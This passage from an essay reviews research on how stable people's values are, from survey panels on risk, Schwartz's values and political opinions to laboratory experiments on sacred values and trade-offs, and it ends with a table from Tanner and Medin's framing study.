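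Goossens and Knoef (2025), in *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, looked for day-to-day changes in people's attitudes to risk and delay. They surveyed 2,020 Dutch people during March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic reached the Netherlands, and 246 of them again in December. Each person made 20 decisions about how to divide €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment. The interest rate varied, and the later payment sometimes had only a 50% or 75% chance of arriving. The researchers used these decisions to estimate how strongly each person avoided risk and discounted the future.

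On days when national hospital admissions rose faster, the respondents were more cautious and more patient. When the daily growth of admissions was 73 percentage points higher, the typical person's risk aversion rose from 1.687 to 1.774, on a scale where 0 is indifference to risk, and their annual discount rate fell from 2.3% to 0.8%. Goossens and Knoef suggest that fear made people avoid risk and that uncertainty made them save.

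But nobody answered every day. About 67 people took part on an average day in March, and they were different people each time, so most of the evidence compares different groups of people. Estimates of changes within the same person were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Answers to simpler questions about risk and patience showed no detectable daily movement either, which Goossens and Knoef attribute to the questions being too coarse. Typical risk aversion was 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December. Preferences may well shift with the news, but this study is stronger evidence that the group's average stayed the same between March and December.

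### Schwartz's circle of values

Values are broader than risk attitudes and closer to what people mean by a stable core. Most recent panels base their measures of values on a theory that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz published in 1992. It arranges ten basic values, which form four groups, in a circle. Actions that serve one value tend to serve its neighbours and work against the values on the opposite side.

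| Group | Values | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation |
| Self-transcendence | universalism, benevolence | Self-enhancement |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence |

"Conservation" here means keeping things orderly and familiar. Protecting nature belongs under universalism, which is concern for everyone and for the natural world. Benevolence is concern for the people one is close to.

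In one of Schwartz's questionnaires, people rate 57 terms, such as "social order", from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). In another, they read descriptions of imaginary people, for instance someone who wants to be very successful, and rate how much they resemble each one. Schwartz assumes that everyone recognises all ten values but that people rank them differently.

Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders aged 25 to 75 for three years and found their value priorities highly stable, except that the stability of women's conservation values peaked at 50 and then declined. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, measured the values of 270 young Italians three times over eight years. Vecchione, Spagnolo and Daniel (2026), in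 *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, did the same with 465 high-school students over three years.

Thalmayer, Saucier and colleagues (2019), in *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood*, used eight other scales, which contrast self-interest with concern for a wider community. They surveyed 864 American adults once a year for four years, and 574 were still answering in the final year. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed the longest of these records, which are German. They cover 18 years of answers from 242 peace activists and sympathisers, and 26 years from 7,833 members of the general public.

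| Panel | Participants | Time between measurements | Retest correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | students aged 15 to 18 | 3 years | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Vecchione and colleagues | adults aged 20 to 28 at the start | 4 years | 0.69, then 0.77 (averages) |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | adults aged 18 to 63 | 1 year | 0.69 to 0.82 |
| Thalmayer and colleagues | the same adults | 3 years | 0.54 to 0.75 |
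| Smallenbroek and colleagues | peace activists, from age 28 to 46 | 3½ years | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| Smallenbroek and colleagues | general public, from age 21 to 45 | 2 to 9 years | 0.32 to 0.72 |

Values clearly settle between the mid-teens and the late twenties, but the evidence for later years is mixed. In the general German panel, most correlations over time kept rising. This fits the view of some political scientists that people form their values early and then keep them, which predicts that correlations will stay high or keep rising. Among the peace activists, however, the correlation for self-transcendence fell from 0.69 in their early thirties to 0.48 in their forties, and Thalmayer and colleagues found no steady rise from one decade of life to the next.

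A correlation describes a whole panel, but some members change much more than others. Vecchione and colleagues also compared each young adult's ranking of the ten values with the same person's ranking four years later. For three-quarters of them, the two rankings correlated above 0.45 over the first four years and above 0.61 over the next four. The remaining quarter had changed their priorities more, or had answered carelessly.

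### Slow drift

Smallenbroek and colleagues conclude that adult values are not stable. They studied activists who had joined a protest movement in their youth, and all four groups of values changed on average. Over 18 years the activists' rating of conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, so in their forties they cared more about politeness, tradition and social order. The rise is nearly 0.4 of a standard deviation, enough to move someone from the middle of the 1999 group to about the 65th percentile. Self-transcendence rose by about 0.2 of a point, and self-enhancement fell by about the same amount. Openness to change dipped during their thirties, when many were raising children and building careers, and then recovered.

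In the general public, conservation also rose, by about 0.4 on a four-point scale, but that survey measured it by asking how important people found a happy relationship and having children. Unsurprisingly, people rated family life higher at 45 than at 21. They may have started to care about something new, or they may have reached an age when an old wish became relevant.

Over 40% of the variation in the activists' ratings lay within individuals, but this figure includes random error. Separate trends fitted for each person explained only about 3 to 6% of the variation. Most of the movement was therefore irregular, with ratings going up in one wave and down in another.

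The activists' correlations also suggest that their underlying values largely lasted despite these shifts. The correlations for the four groups of values averaged about 0.6 between neighbouring waves, which were 3½ years apart. They were only slightly lower, at roughly 0.55 to 0.58, across all pairs of waves, which were about eight years apart on average. If people had steadily drifted from their old positions, the correlations over longer gaps should have been much lower.

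Correlations fall faster over shorter periods. *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) reviews earlier work on people whose lives had not changed much and gives correlations of about 0.90 after a month and 0.60 after two years. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differ and people may remember their answers for a month. It is consistent with part of a person's answer changing within a year or two while the rest hardly changes for a long time.

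Average changes are slow in other panels too. Thalmayer and colleagues found that people became less self-interested as they aged, but so slowly that a shift of one standard deviation would take about 52 years. In Leijen's panel, security became more important to all four generations while conformity and achievement held steady, and Millennials changed the most. Since every generation moved at once, events of the time are a more likely cause than ageing.

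When values do change, they seem to change together. Bardi and colleagues ran four longitudinal studies, the first with 811 high-school students, that differed in country, language, questionnaire and time span. In all four, people who came to care more about one value tended to care slightly more about its neighbours on the circle and less about the values opposite. Vecchione and colleagues found the same pattern in both of their panels. Bardi and colleagues also found that people who had been through more life-changing events changed their values more, and that age made little difference once they accounted for those events.

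One proposed explanation for the pattern is that holding opposed values is uncomfortable. For example, an employee may come to care more about both conformity and self-direction. When his manager tells him to do something he objects to, he will feel torn whatever he does, and he will feel torn again the next time. After enough of these conflicts, he gives up one of the values.

The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. Researchers often score each of Schwartz's values relative to the person's own average rating, so when one value's score rises, others must fall. But this doesn't explain why the values that fall are on the opposite side of the circle. Passing moods could also produce the pattern, if someone who feels adventurous on the day of the survey rates stimulation higher and security lower. Moods are a weaker explanation for changes that build up over several waves, as they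 did among the high-school students whom Vecchione and colleagues followed.

### Forty years in Parliament

Very long panels are rare. Replication Index's *Personality over time* (2021) describes an early one, in which psychologist E. Lowell Kelly questioned engaged couples in the 1930s and again twenty years later. Their values had lasted, but imperfectly.

Searing, Jacoby and Tyner (2018), in *The Endurance of Politicians’ Values Over Four Decades*, doubled that interval. Members of the British House of Commons ranked a set of values by importance in 1971–73, and the same people did so again in 2012–16. The method came from the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Unlike a rating, a ranking does not let someone call everything important, so a politician who moves equality up the list has to move something else down.

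The rankings were very stable. Searing and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that politicians form settled value systems by their early thirties and largely keep them into retirement. The main British parties changed their ideologies drastically over the same decades. The researchers attribute this to the parties recruiting new people with new views, while the older members stayed much the same.

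This is the best evidence that a ranking of values can last for most of an adult life, but there are reasons to discount it a little. The study began with sitting members of Parliament, so it is better evidence that their values lasted than of when those values formed. Any panel also loses people to death and refusal over forty years, and those who remain may have led steadier lives than those who drop out. Politicians are also unusual because they spend their careers defending their values in public, where colleagues and journalists notice any change. There is some evidence that ordinary voters' values last too. In a British household panel that ran from 1991 to 2007, people's views on equality and free enterprise were more stable than their attachment to a party, according to *Core political values and the long-term shaping of partisanship* (2020).

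Rankings can also make people look more stable than they are, because most people rank values in a similar order. The German activists on average put self-transcendence far above the other groups of values and self-enhancement far below. One activist's ranking from 1999 would probably agree quite well with a different activist's ranking from 2017, but that wouldn't show that anyone's values had persisted. The study of high-school students corrected for this by looking only at how each student differed from the typical one, which lowered the average match between a student's earlier and later profiles from 0.66 to 0.45. The politicians' stability needs the same correction before it counts as evidence of a lasting core particular to each person.

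A core value can drift and still count as persistent if the person ranks most plans the same way as before. Suppose a woman weighs a job abroad, which scores 0.8 on openness and 0.3 on security, against her present job, which scores 0.4 and 0.8. If she gives openness a weight of 0.6 and security 0.4, the job abroad wins by 0.60 to 0.56. If both weights drift to 0.5, her present job wins by 0.60 to 0.55. A job that scored higher on both values would have won with either set of weights. Drift of the size found in these panels would therefore mostly change close decisions, although a career or a marriage can depend on a close decision.

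By this standard, many adults' values persist fairly well, and better than their answers to any single gambling task. But they change too much to be a single fixed V from age thirty to sixty. Some people reorder their priorities within a few years, and even those who don't may come to care somewhat more about order and other people and somewhat less about success.

### What self-ratings leave open

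All of these value panels rely on self-reports, and there is a good argument for using them. Someone who rates her own willingness to take risks can draw on memories of hundreds of occasions, while a laboratory task records a few minutes in an artificial situation. That may be part of the reason self-descriptions are so much more reliable than tasks. But a reliable self-description can still measure something different from what a task measures. The steadiest risk measures were self-descriptions, and they hardly agreed with the choices people made for money.

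A rating can also stay the same while the trait it measures changes. Suppose a man calls himself adventurous at 25 because he hitchhikes across continents, and at 65 because he still goes camping when his friends prefer hotels. Both times he compares himself with people his own age, so his answer stays the same although his tolerance for discomfort has shrunk. The meaning of the words can change too. Smallenbroek and colleagues suggest that "social order" may have meant something particular to Germans who grew up in a divided country under the threat of nuclear war. Thalmayer and colleagues found that people in different decades of life answered some items in ways that were not strictly comparable, and dropping items did not solve the problem for two of their eight scales.

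As with the wines and keyboards, a stable ranking of values does not determine how much of one a person would trade for another. Someone may put security above adventure all her life without having a settled view of how much adventure she would give up for a little more security.

The panels also can't show what produces a steady answer. A woman who has rated honesty highly for thirty years may consult that standard whenever she is tempted to lie. Or she may have a settled picture of herself as an honest person and consult it only when a researcher asks. Her answers would be the same in both cases, and researchers could distinguish the two only by looking at her opinions and conduct.

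## Panel and behavioural studies: whether lasting values steer opinions and actions

The woman who has rated honesty highly for thirty years passes the test of control only if she would have chosen differently had she valued honesty less. If she would have made the same choices anyway, she was judging her plans by something else, and honesty was not part of her V, even if she sincerely reported that it was.

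Political scientists have studied whether lasting values steer people's opinions on public policy, and psychologists have studied whether they steer everyday behaviour. Defenders of core values should find it easier to show an effect on opinions, because bringing an opinion into line with a value takes almost no effort or sacrifice.

### Missing principles or vague questions

Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) reported on Americans who had answered the same policy questions up to three times, in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that many people had no real opinion on these issues and no broader principle that would keep an opinion stable.

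Converse's main evidence was that people's answers from 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 just as well as their answers from 1958 did, which would not happen if people were gradually changing their minds. He found only two models that fitted this pattern. In one, people deliberately switched sides every time, which he dismissed as nonsense. In the other, his "black and white" model, some people have a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. If a share p of the public has a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is p + (1 − p)/2. If that share is 0.65, p is 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion on a typical question.

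Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, explains how Converse tested the model. Under the model, anyone who switched sides between the first two waves was guessing, so their answers in 1958 and 1960 should be unrelated. Those who stayed on one side include both believers and guessers who gave the same answer twice by chance. If 30% of respondents are believers and half of the other 70% stay on one side by chance, believers make up 0.3/0.65 = 46% of those who stayed, and that group's answers in 1958 and 1960 should correlate at about 0.46. The model's predictions were almost perfect for a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity. The other questions fitted less well, and Converse supposed that a small third group had genuinely changed their minds.

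Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, explained the same data without assuming that some people were guessing. If everyone has a fixed opinion but the questions are vague, random error will lower the correlation between answers as much after two years as after four, as with the gambling tasks. When Achen estimated the vagueness of the questions and corrected for it, nearly all the inconsistency disappeared.

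Converse and Achen disagreed about whether the error came from the questions or from the people. Converse found that respondents who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in their interviews answered the standard question on it much more consistently. He argued that a question can't simply be bad if it works well for people who care about the subject. Achen, however, found only slight differences across the public in how well people understood the questions.

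Smith thinks Converse and his critics both made their distinctions too sharp. Converse divided people into those with real attitudes and those with none, though many people probably have weak or confused ones. Some of his critics assumed that a stable attitude lies beneath every answer, so any variation in answers would look like error. Smith also gives evidence that people make up some of their answers. When a survey asked Americans to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, 4.7% said they didn't know, compared with 22.4% when the interviewer offered "don't know" as an option.

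Even if Achen is right about the noise, steady opinions might come from values, from loyalty to a party or from habit. Converse found that party loyalty was far more stable than any of the policy opinions. He thought this ironic because in theory "the policy is the end, and the party is the means", so one would expect people to keep their ends longer than their means.

### Opinions that match a value

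If values stabilise opinions, people should keep an opinion that matches their values longer than one that clashes with them. Dias (2025), in *Are Principled Opinions More Likely to Stick?*, notes that researchers had assumed this for decades but had tested it directly only once, with 301 residents of a small American city. He tested it with two much larger panels. One followed 21,243 Germans from 2017 to 2021 and included 43 suitable policy questions, and the other followed 1,321 Dutch people from 2013 to 2023 and included 11.

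Dias used two of Schwartz's four groups of values, self-transcendence and conservation. He reviewed earlier research to identify the opinions that usually go with each group. For example, people high in self-transcendence tend to favour easier asylum, so Dias counted such a person's opinion as matching her values if she agreed that the Netherlands should make asylum easier to obtain, and as clashing if she disagreed. He then checked whether each person gave the same answer in the next wave, on average about seven months later in Germany and thirteen in the Netherlands.

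People were only slightly more likely to repeat matching opinions exactly. In the German panel, they repeated 54.1% of matching opinions and 51.2% of the others. The gap was wider when Dias checked only whether people stayed on the same side of an issue. In the Dutch panel, they did so for 84.4% of matching opinions and 70.7% of the others. But this gap is only about 3 percentage points in both panels in a regression in his appendix that adjusts for education, age, political interest and how extreme each opinion was.

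Both panels measured each person's values only once, when she joined, so if her values later changed, Dias would have misjudged which of her opinions matched them. He found little sign of this. In the German panel, the link between values and opinions was 97% as strong after five years as at the start. In a third panel, of 6,956 Germans who reported their values repeatedly, the values moved by less than 1% of the scale in a typical month, while policy opinions moved by 3.5%. This comparison somewhat overstates how much more stable the values are, because each value score averages several questions and so contains less random error than a single opinion does.

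Values may affect which opinion people hold even if they have little effect on how long people keep it. Dias also estimated how much opinions in the German panel differ between people at the bottom and top of each value scale who are alike in party, age, sex, education and other values. Both values and opinions are scored from 0 to 1.

| Opinion | Effect of conservation | Effect of self-transcendence |
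|---|---|---|
| Germany needs an annual limit on refugees | +0.59 | −0.46 |
| Germany should spend more on defence | +0.22 | −0.15 |
| The government should tax carbon dioxide emissions | −0.19 | +0.35 |
| The state should nationalise the main businesses | +0.07 | +0.04 |

Some of these effects are large, but few people are at the extremes. Two Germans who differ by 0.2 on conservation would differ by about 0.12 in their support for a limit on refugees, or half a step on a five-point scale. Across all issues, values explained only about 2% of the variation in opinions that remained after Dias accounted for average differences between people and between questions.

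Values also had a stronger effect on the opinions of people who were more educated or more interested in politics. Moving from the bottom to the top of a value scale shifted opinions by about 0.04 among the least educated Germans and about 0.20 among the most educated. The figures were almost the same when people were grouped by political interest instead. This would make sense if people use their values to judge policies, because they need some idea of what a policy will do, and educated or interested people are more likely to have one. It could also mean that educated people are better at giving consistent answers.

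Dias suggests that a person may have to change her opinions to stay true to her values. Someone who cares a great deal about security may want Germany to spend more on defence. If spending then rises sharply, or Russia starts to arm in response, the same concern may lead her to oppose a further increase. Her opinion would have reversed even though the same value controlled it throughout. How long an opinion lasts is therefore a poor test of whether a value controls it. A better test would be whether the opinion changes when the value or the relevant facts do.

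### Following a party

Dias found that people's opinions lasted much longer when those opinions agreed with their party. Among Germans whose opinion clashed with their values, those who agreed with their party were 25.8 percentage points more likely to stay on the same side of an issue than those who didn't. The difference was 21.5 points among Germans whose opinion matched their values. People whose opinion matched a value were only 6.6 points more likely to stay on the same side if they disagreed with their party, and 2.3 points more likely if they agreed with it.

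The regression table in the appendix differs from these figures. It gives party differences of 10.4 and 18.2 points, and among people who disagreed with their party, it shows that opinions matching their values were about 5 points less stable than opinions clashing with them. Party matters more than values in both versions, but the versions differ on whether values help stabilise the opinions of people who disagree with their party.

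When people follow a party, their values may still control their opinions indirectly. A voter with no time to study pension reform, for example, might copy a party that she trusts to share her values. The British panel in *Core political values and the long-term shaping of partisanship* lends this some support, since people's views on equality and free enterprise predicted their later party loyalty far better than party loyalty predicted their later views.

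But if people chose parties for their values, supporters of different parties should differ clearly in what they value. In Dias's German panel, party accounted for only 4% of the variation in conservation and 9% in self-transcendence. The Dutch figures were 19% and 10%. Dias also cites an American experiment in which Republicans, especially those who called themselves conservative, readily supported liberal policies after hearing that Donald Trump had endorsed them. Trust in him could explain this if the policies were unfamiliar, but it explains it less easily if people could see that the policies conflicted with their values.

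In *The Impact of Values on Issue Stances*, Vishwanath (2025) gives values a much larger role. He used six American panels conducted between 1992 and 2020 to study traditionalist and egalitarian values, and found that these values drove changes in individual voters' policy views, with effects at least as large as those of party or ideology. They also shaped opinions on issues that were new at the time, such as welfare reform in the 1990s and transgender policy in the 2010s. New issues are a good test of whether values steer opinions because people have no old answer to repeat, although they can still adopt their party's.

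The two researchers probably disagree partly because they counted different things as values. Traditionalism and egalitarianism are much closer to policy than Schwartz's values are. Dias warns that such political values may merely summarise opinions people already hold, and that politicians can shape these values. He chose Schwartz's values because they apply to the whole of life and form by about age eleven, before most people learn much about politics. This also makes them better candidates for a lasting V. The values that seem to affect opinions most strongly may therefore be too narrow to guide a person's other plans.

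### Everyday behaviour

Psychologists usually study the link between values and behaviour by asking people how important a value is to them and how often they do things that express it. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found that the strength of the link varied a great deal:

- strong for stimulation and tradition
- moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction
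- marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence

The marginal group doesn't fit easily with the idea of a stable core. It includes security, as well as honesty, which Schwartz counts as part of benevolence. Social pressure may explain some of this. Most people lock their front doors and help friends move house, whether or not they rate security and benevolence highly.

*Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* (Lee, Bardi and colleagues, 2022) reports that earlier research usually found a weak to moderate link between values and behaviour. By a common convention, that means a correlation between about 0.1 and 0.3. At 0.3, of two people picked at random, the one who rates a value higher will also report more of the matching behaviour about 60% of the time.

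Lee and colleagues estimated the link between values and behaviour separately at different levels of importance, and found it was stronger among people who rated a value highly. The same pattern appeared in behaviour that circumstances constrain, such as the share of people's spending that goes on clothes and shoes. This supports the case for core values, since a person's core presumably consists of the values they rate most highly. But Dias found that agreement with a party predicted the stability of political opinions better than values did, even among the third of people to whom each value mattered most.

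Both these behavioural findings rely at least partly on people's own accounts of what they do. A woman who thinks of herself as adventurous may rate adventure highly and also remember her adventures better than her quiet weekends. Her self-image would then strengthen the correlation between values and reported behaviour without much affecting what she does.

On the other hand, a value with little influence on any single act can have a large influence over many. Suppose that each of n acts has a correlation of 0.2 with a value, and that the acts have nothing else in common. The correlation between the value and the total is then

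0.2√n / √(1 + 0.04(n − 1)),

which comes to 0.67 for twenty acts. This rescues the control test less than it might seem to. Researchers who ask how often someone does something are already adding up many acts, and they still tend to find modest correlations. V also has to pick a plan on each occasion, and a value that only tilts the total leaves most of the individual choices to something else.

### Bringing a value to mind

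A correlation can't establish that a value causes behaviour, so some experimenters try to strengthen a value and see whether behaviour changes. In 2009 the psychologist Gregory Maio and his colleagues did this by priming, which means bringing an idea to mind shortly before a task. People primed with achievement did better at a puzzle and helped the experimenter less, while people primed with benevolence did worse and helped more. Priming security made people tidier and less curious, and priming self-direction had the opposite effect. These results fit Schwartz's circle, which puts the values in each pair on opposite sides.

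However, these priming results need independent replication before they count as strong evidence, because other laboratories have repeated several famous priming experiments from those years and failed to find the original effects. Even if the effects are real, they only partly support the idea of a stable core. If a few words from an experimenter can determine whether someone acts on achievement or benevolence, the situation sets how much each value counts, as it might for the doctor torn between honesty and kindness.

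### One value, different actions

Two people can also act differently because they apply the same value differently. Psychologists call the concrete forms that people give to a value its instantiations, and Roccas and Sagiv's edited book on values and behaviour has a chapter on them. For example, two sisters might both care deeply about their families' security, but one keeps her savings in the bank while the other buys a flat to rent out. A researcher who counts only bank savings as a sign of valuing security will conclude that the value affects only the first sister's behaviour. If people who value security are evenly split between these two choices, he may find almost no correlation between the value and saving, even though they all chose what to do with their money for the sake of security.

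The sisters may differ only in their beliefs, for instance about inflation and house prices. In that case they could share the same V, and each should change her plan if her beliefs proved wrong. But one of them may just be copying their parents and calling it security. She would then keep her money in the bank even after inflation had wiped out most of its value.

This defence of values can easily go too far. If a researcher counts any action as an expression of security once he has heard the person's reasons, no behaviour could show that the value lacked control. His account would be as uninformative as the standard that combined shopping, seating and chess. He could instead ask each sister in advance what security requires of her and what would change her mind, then see whether she acts accordingly. He would learn most from occasions when doing so meant giving something up, which questions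 about opinions and everyday habits rarely capture.

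## Laboratory experiments on sacred values

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary benefits. For example, someone may hold that no amount of money could justify felling an ancient forest or letting a child die. Such refusals are good candidates for a stable core, because the experiments with bets and anchors mostly shifted the rates at which people trade one thing for another, and a person who refuses to trade seems to have no such rate.

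### Refusing every price

Many experimenters call sacred values "protected values", the term Baron and Spranca used in *Protected Values* (1997). In the usual test, participants read about an act, such as causing the extinction of a fish species, and choose one of three answers: they don't object to it, it is acceptable if the benefits are great enough, or it is unacceptable however great the benefits. Experimenters count the third answer as a sacred value.

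Baron and Spranca proposed that sacred values come from rules about what a person may do, and not from a view about which outcomes are best. If so, people who refuse a trade should also tend to

- ignore quantity, so that a small violation is as bad as a large one
- care about their own part in the harm, even if it would happen without them
- think that the rule binds everyone, whatever anyone's opinion of it
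- feel angry at the thought of the trade
- deny that anyone ever really has to make it.

All of these tendencies correlated with refusing trade-offs in their five studies. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) gives some examples. People with a sacred value for forests tend to say that destroying a small forest is just as bad as destroying a large one. They also tend to say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase wouldn't affect the company or other investors.

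The focus on acts is clearest when doing nothing causes more harm. In one scenario, a dam threatens 20 species of fish. Opening it for a month each year would save them but wipe out 2 other species downstream. Some people would leave the dam shut. This is omission bias, a preference for allowing harm over causing equal or lesser harm. Ritov and Baron's *Protected values and omission bias* (1999) reports three experiments in which people with sacred values had a stronger omission bias. Baron and Leshner found the same link, but it was modest. People who held more sacred values tended to accept causing less harm to prevent a greater harm (correlation −0.35).

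Other people's reactions also help keep sacred values in place. Philip Tetlock distinguishes a taboo trade-off, which sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, from a tragic trade-off, which sets two sacred values against each other. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy and saving the hospital $1 million. *Attending to Moral Values*, by Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, reports that participants disliked him more if he chose the money, and more still if he had thought about it for a long time. When he had to choose between two boys, they preferred him to take his time. People who had merely considered a taboo trade-off were afterwards more willing to sign up as organ donors, as if to make up for it.

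If even thinking about a price is shameful, people have a reason to say "never" whether or not they mean it. An experimenter therefore can't assume that a refusal reflects how the person would score their own plans.

### An infinite price or a rule

Economists describe trade-offs by a rate of substitution, the amount of one good that makes up for losing a unit of another. If a woman would accept the loss of an acre of woodland for £500, her rate is £500 per acre. If no sum would be enough, her rate is infinite. Baron and Leshner define a sacred value in economic terms as an infinite rate of substitution. Such values are a problem for anyone who values a forest by averaging people's answers, because one infinite answer makes the average infinite.

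Infinity can't simply go into V as the score of an acre. Losing one acre and losing a hundred would both score minus infinity, and V could not tell them apart. A lexicographic ranking, which works like alphabetical order, avoids this problem. It compares plans by the amount of forest first and looks at money only to break ties. If F is the forest that a plan preserves and M is the money it brings in, plan x beats plan y when

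F(x) > F(y), or F(x) = F(y) and M(x) > M(y).

The planner can also refuse by applying a constraint. She first rules out every plan in which she cuts down any forest, then picks the remaining plan with the highest V. Her V can still treat forests as an ordinary good that can be traded off against others.

Both planners turn down money for felling an acre, but they part ways in other cases:

| Choice | Forest always comes first | Felling is forbidden |
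|---|---|---|
| Fell 2 acres to stop someone else felling 20 | Fell the 2 acres | Refuse |
| Spend spare money on protecting forests or on a holiday | Protect forests | Either |
| Accept a tiny risk of felling an acre for a huge benefit | Refuse | Depends on whether the rule covers risks |
| Fell 1 acre for a small benefit or 2 acres for a large one | Fell 1 acre | No permitted plan |

Hardly anyone lives as though one good always came first. Iliev and colleagues point out that someone who gave one thing infinite value should spend all her time and money on it, which they find implausible. Even a parent who valued a child this way would have to look after herself to keep caring for the child, and presumably wouldn't risk jail by breaking into a closed pharmacy for a thermometer. The omission bias that Ritov and Baron found also fits a constraint better than it fits infinite value, since a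 person who put fish species above everything else would open the dam. However, a constraint gives a planner no guidance when every available plan breaks it.

### Exceptions and small risks

Baron and Leshner suspected that people often say "never" because they haven't thought of an exception. In their first experiment, they read 13 acts to 50 students, who on average called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. Eating tuna when the fishing boats kill many dolphins was rejected in this way by 28% of the students, and a company dumping its trash in a river by 90%. The interviewer then asked the students to imagine benefits that would make each act they had rejected acceptable. They imagined such benefits for 53% of their refusals, but withdrew only about 10% of the refusals.

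A later experiment with 63 people had more effect. Some of them looked for exceptions on four of eight issues, and their refusals to trade on those issues fell from 48% to 34%. On the other four, refusals hardly changed, from 46% to 47%, so the effect didn't extend to issues they hadn't been asked about. Across all the groups, people who had refused a trade came up with an exception in 33 cases and withdrew the refusal in 17 of them.

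People who keep a refusal after naming an exception may still be consistent. In 20 of the 33 cases, the exception was a like-for-like trade, such as sacrificing one species to save several. Someone can accept that trade and still refuse to sell a species for any amount of money. People who withdrew their refusals because of such an exception may have been stating their position more exactly rather than giving it up.

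People who gave a value infinite weight would reject even a tiny risk to it, but some people who call a harm unacceptable will accept a small chance of it. In another experiment, 49 people imagined that they were officials deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included the extinction of a wild plant, and the possible benefits included halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries. When the benefit was certain and the harm had a 1 in 10 chance, people who had said that no benefit could justify the harm approved the wheat in 7.5% of cases. When the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, they approved it in 43%. People who had not ruled out the harm approved the wheat in 34% of cases at the higher risk and 86% at the lower.

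Because people might treat 1 in 10 million as zero, Baron and Leshner ran a further experiment in which they varied the amount of harm, from one instance to 125, as well as its probability. Larger amounts put people off about as much when the value was sacred as when it was not, which would not be expected if sacred values were insensitive to quantity. People accepted 36% of the risks to their sacred values if they rated the risks first, but 18% if they had already answered the questions that identified those values as sacred.

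Baron and Leshner call sacred values "strong opinions, weakly held". That description fits many of the answers they collected, though about nine in ten of the refusals in the first experiment survived the search for exceptions. Part of the problem is that the test treats a student who has just heard about a company dumping trash the same as someone who has spent her life cleaning up rivers. Iliev and colleagues similarly point out that an undergraduate and a Greenpeace activist might give the same answer about old forests but behave very differently. Baron and Leshner say that their results don't bear on actual behaviour, and refusals in real disputes are a more demanding test.

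### When some harm is unavoidable

The last row of the table above, in which every plan involves felling, is close to an experiment that Berman and Kupor (2020), in *Moral choice when harming is unavoidable*, carried out with 396 people. About three-quarters of them said that cutting down tropical rainforest trees was unacceptable however great the benefits. Everyone then faced two choices, in varying order:

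- one water-treatment plant and no felling, or five plants and one acre felled
- one plant and one acre felled, or five plants and two acres felled

Both choices offer four extra plants for one extra acre. Of the people with a sacred value for the rainforest, 42.0% took the extra plants in the first choice and 67.1% in the second. Among the others, the figures were 68.4% and 74.0%, a difference that could be due to chance.

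If those people had always put forest first, they would have chosen the plan that felled less both times. The second time, two-thirds of them chose the plan that felled more. A constraint against felling forest explains this better. When both plans break that rule, it no longer favors either one, so the person chooses by her ordinary V, in which four water-treatment plants are worth more than an acre of trees.

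The constraint can't have been absolute for everyone, though. Four in ten people with a sacred value for the rainforest accepted the first trade, shortly after saying that no benefit could justify it. A simple alternative is a V that includes a fixed charge K for felling any trees at all, plus a smaller cost c for each acre:

V = benefit of the plants − K (if any trees are felled) − c × acres felled.

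Suppose that the four extra plants are worth 10, K is 20 and c is 3. The person refuses the first acre because its penalty is 23, but accepts the second because its penalty is only 3. Someone with a K of 5 would accept both. On this account, a large enough benefit can outweigh a sacred value, and the benefit needed depends mostly on the penalty for breaking the rule and only a little on how much damage follows.

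The two choices differ in their outcomes, so switching between them is not a framing effect. Wording could still matter, because it may affect what people count as a new violation. Berman and Kupor suggest that people might resist a second harmful act more if it came a month after the first than if it came moments later. If so, K would apply once or twice depending on how a person grouped her acts.

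The reluctance to do any harm at all affects choices about real money as well as answers about hypothetical forests. Berman and Kupor let 331 registered Democrats and Republicans choose a donation that the researchers would make if the participant won a raffle. In one version, participants could give $2 to their own side and nothing to the other, or $4 to their own side and $1 to the other. Only 35.1% chose the $4 option. When the researchers added $2 for the opposing side to both options, 67.5% chose it. These participants had not said, however, that their party was sacred to them.

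### Rewording the outcomes

A moral constraint could help a person make the same choice when the wording of the options changes. Someone who asks only whether she has a duty to act has no reason to care whether an outcome is described in terms of people saved or people lost. Tanner and Medin tested this in *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* (2004), using four environmental scenarios with 78 students.

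In one scenario, polluted drinking water threatens the health of 720 children. A vaccination programme would certainly protect 240 of them. Without it, there is a one-third chance that all 720 stay healthy and a two-thirds chance that none do. The negative wording describes the same outcomes in terms of harm, so vaccination means 480 children will certainly suffer. In other versions, vaccination is the gamble and doing nothing has the certain outcome.

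Tanner and Medin compared 21 students who had a sacred value in at most one scenario with 31 who had sacred values in three or four scenarios. The table shows the percentage of choices in favour of acting.

| Sacred values | Wording | Acting has a certain outcome | Acting is a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Positive | 69% | 13% |
| Few | Negative | 31% | 69% |
| Many | Positive | 80% | 56% |
| Many | Negative | 69% | 58% |

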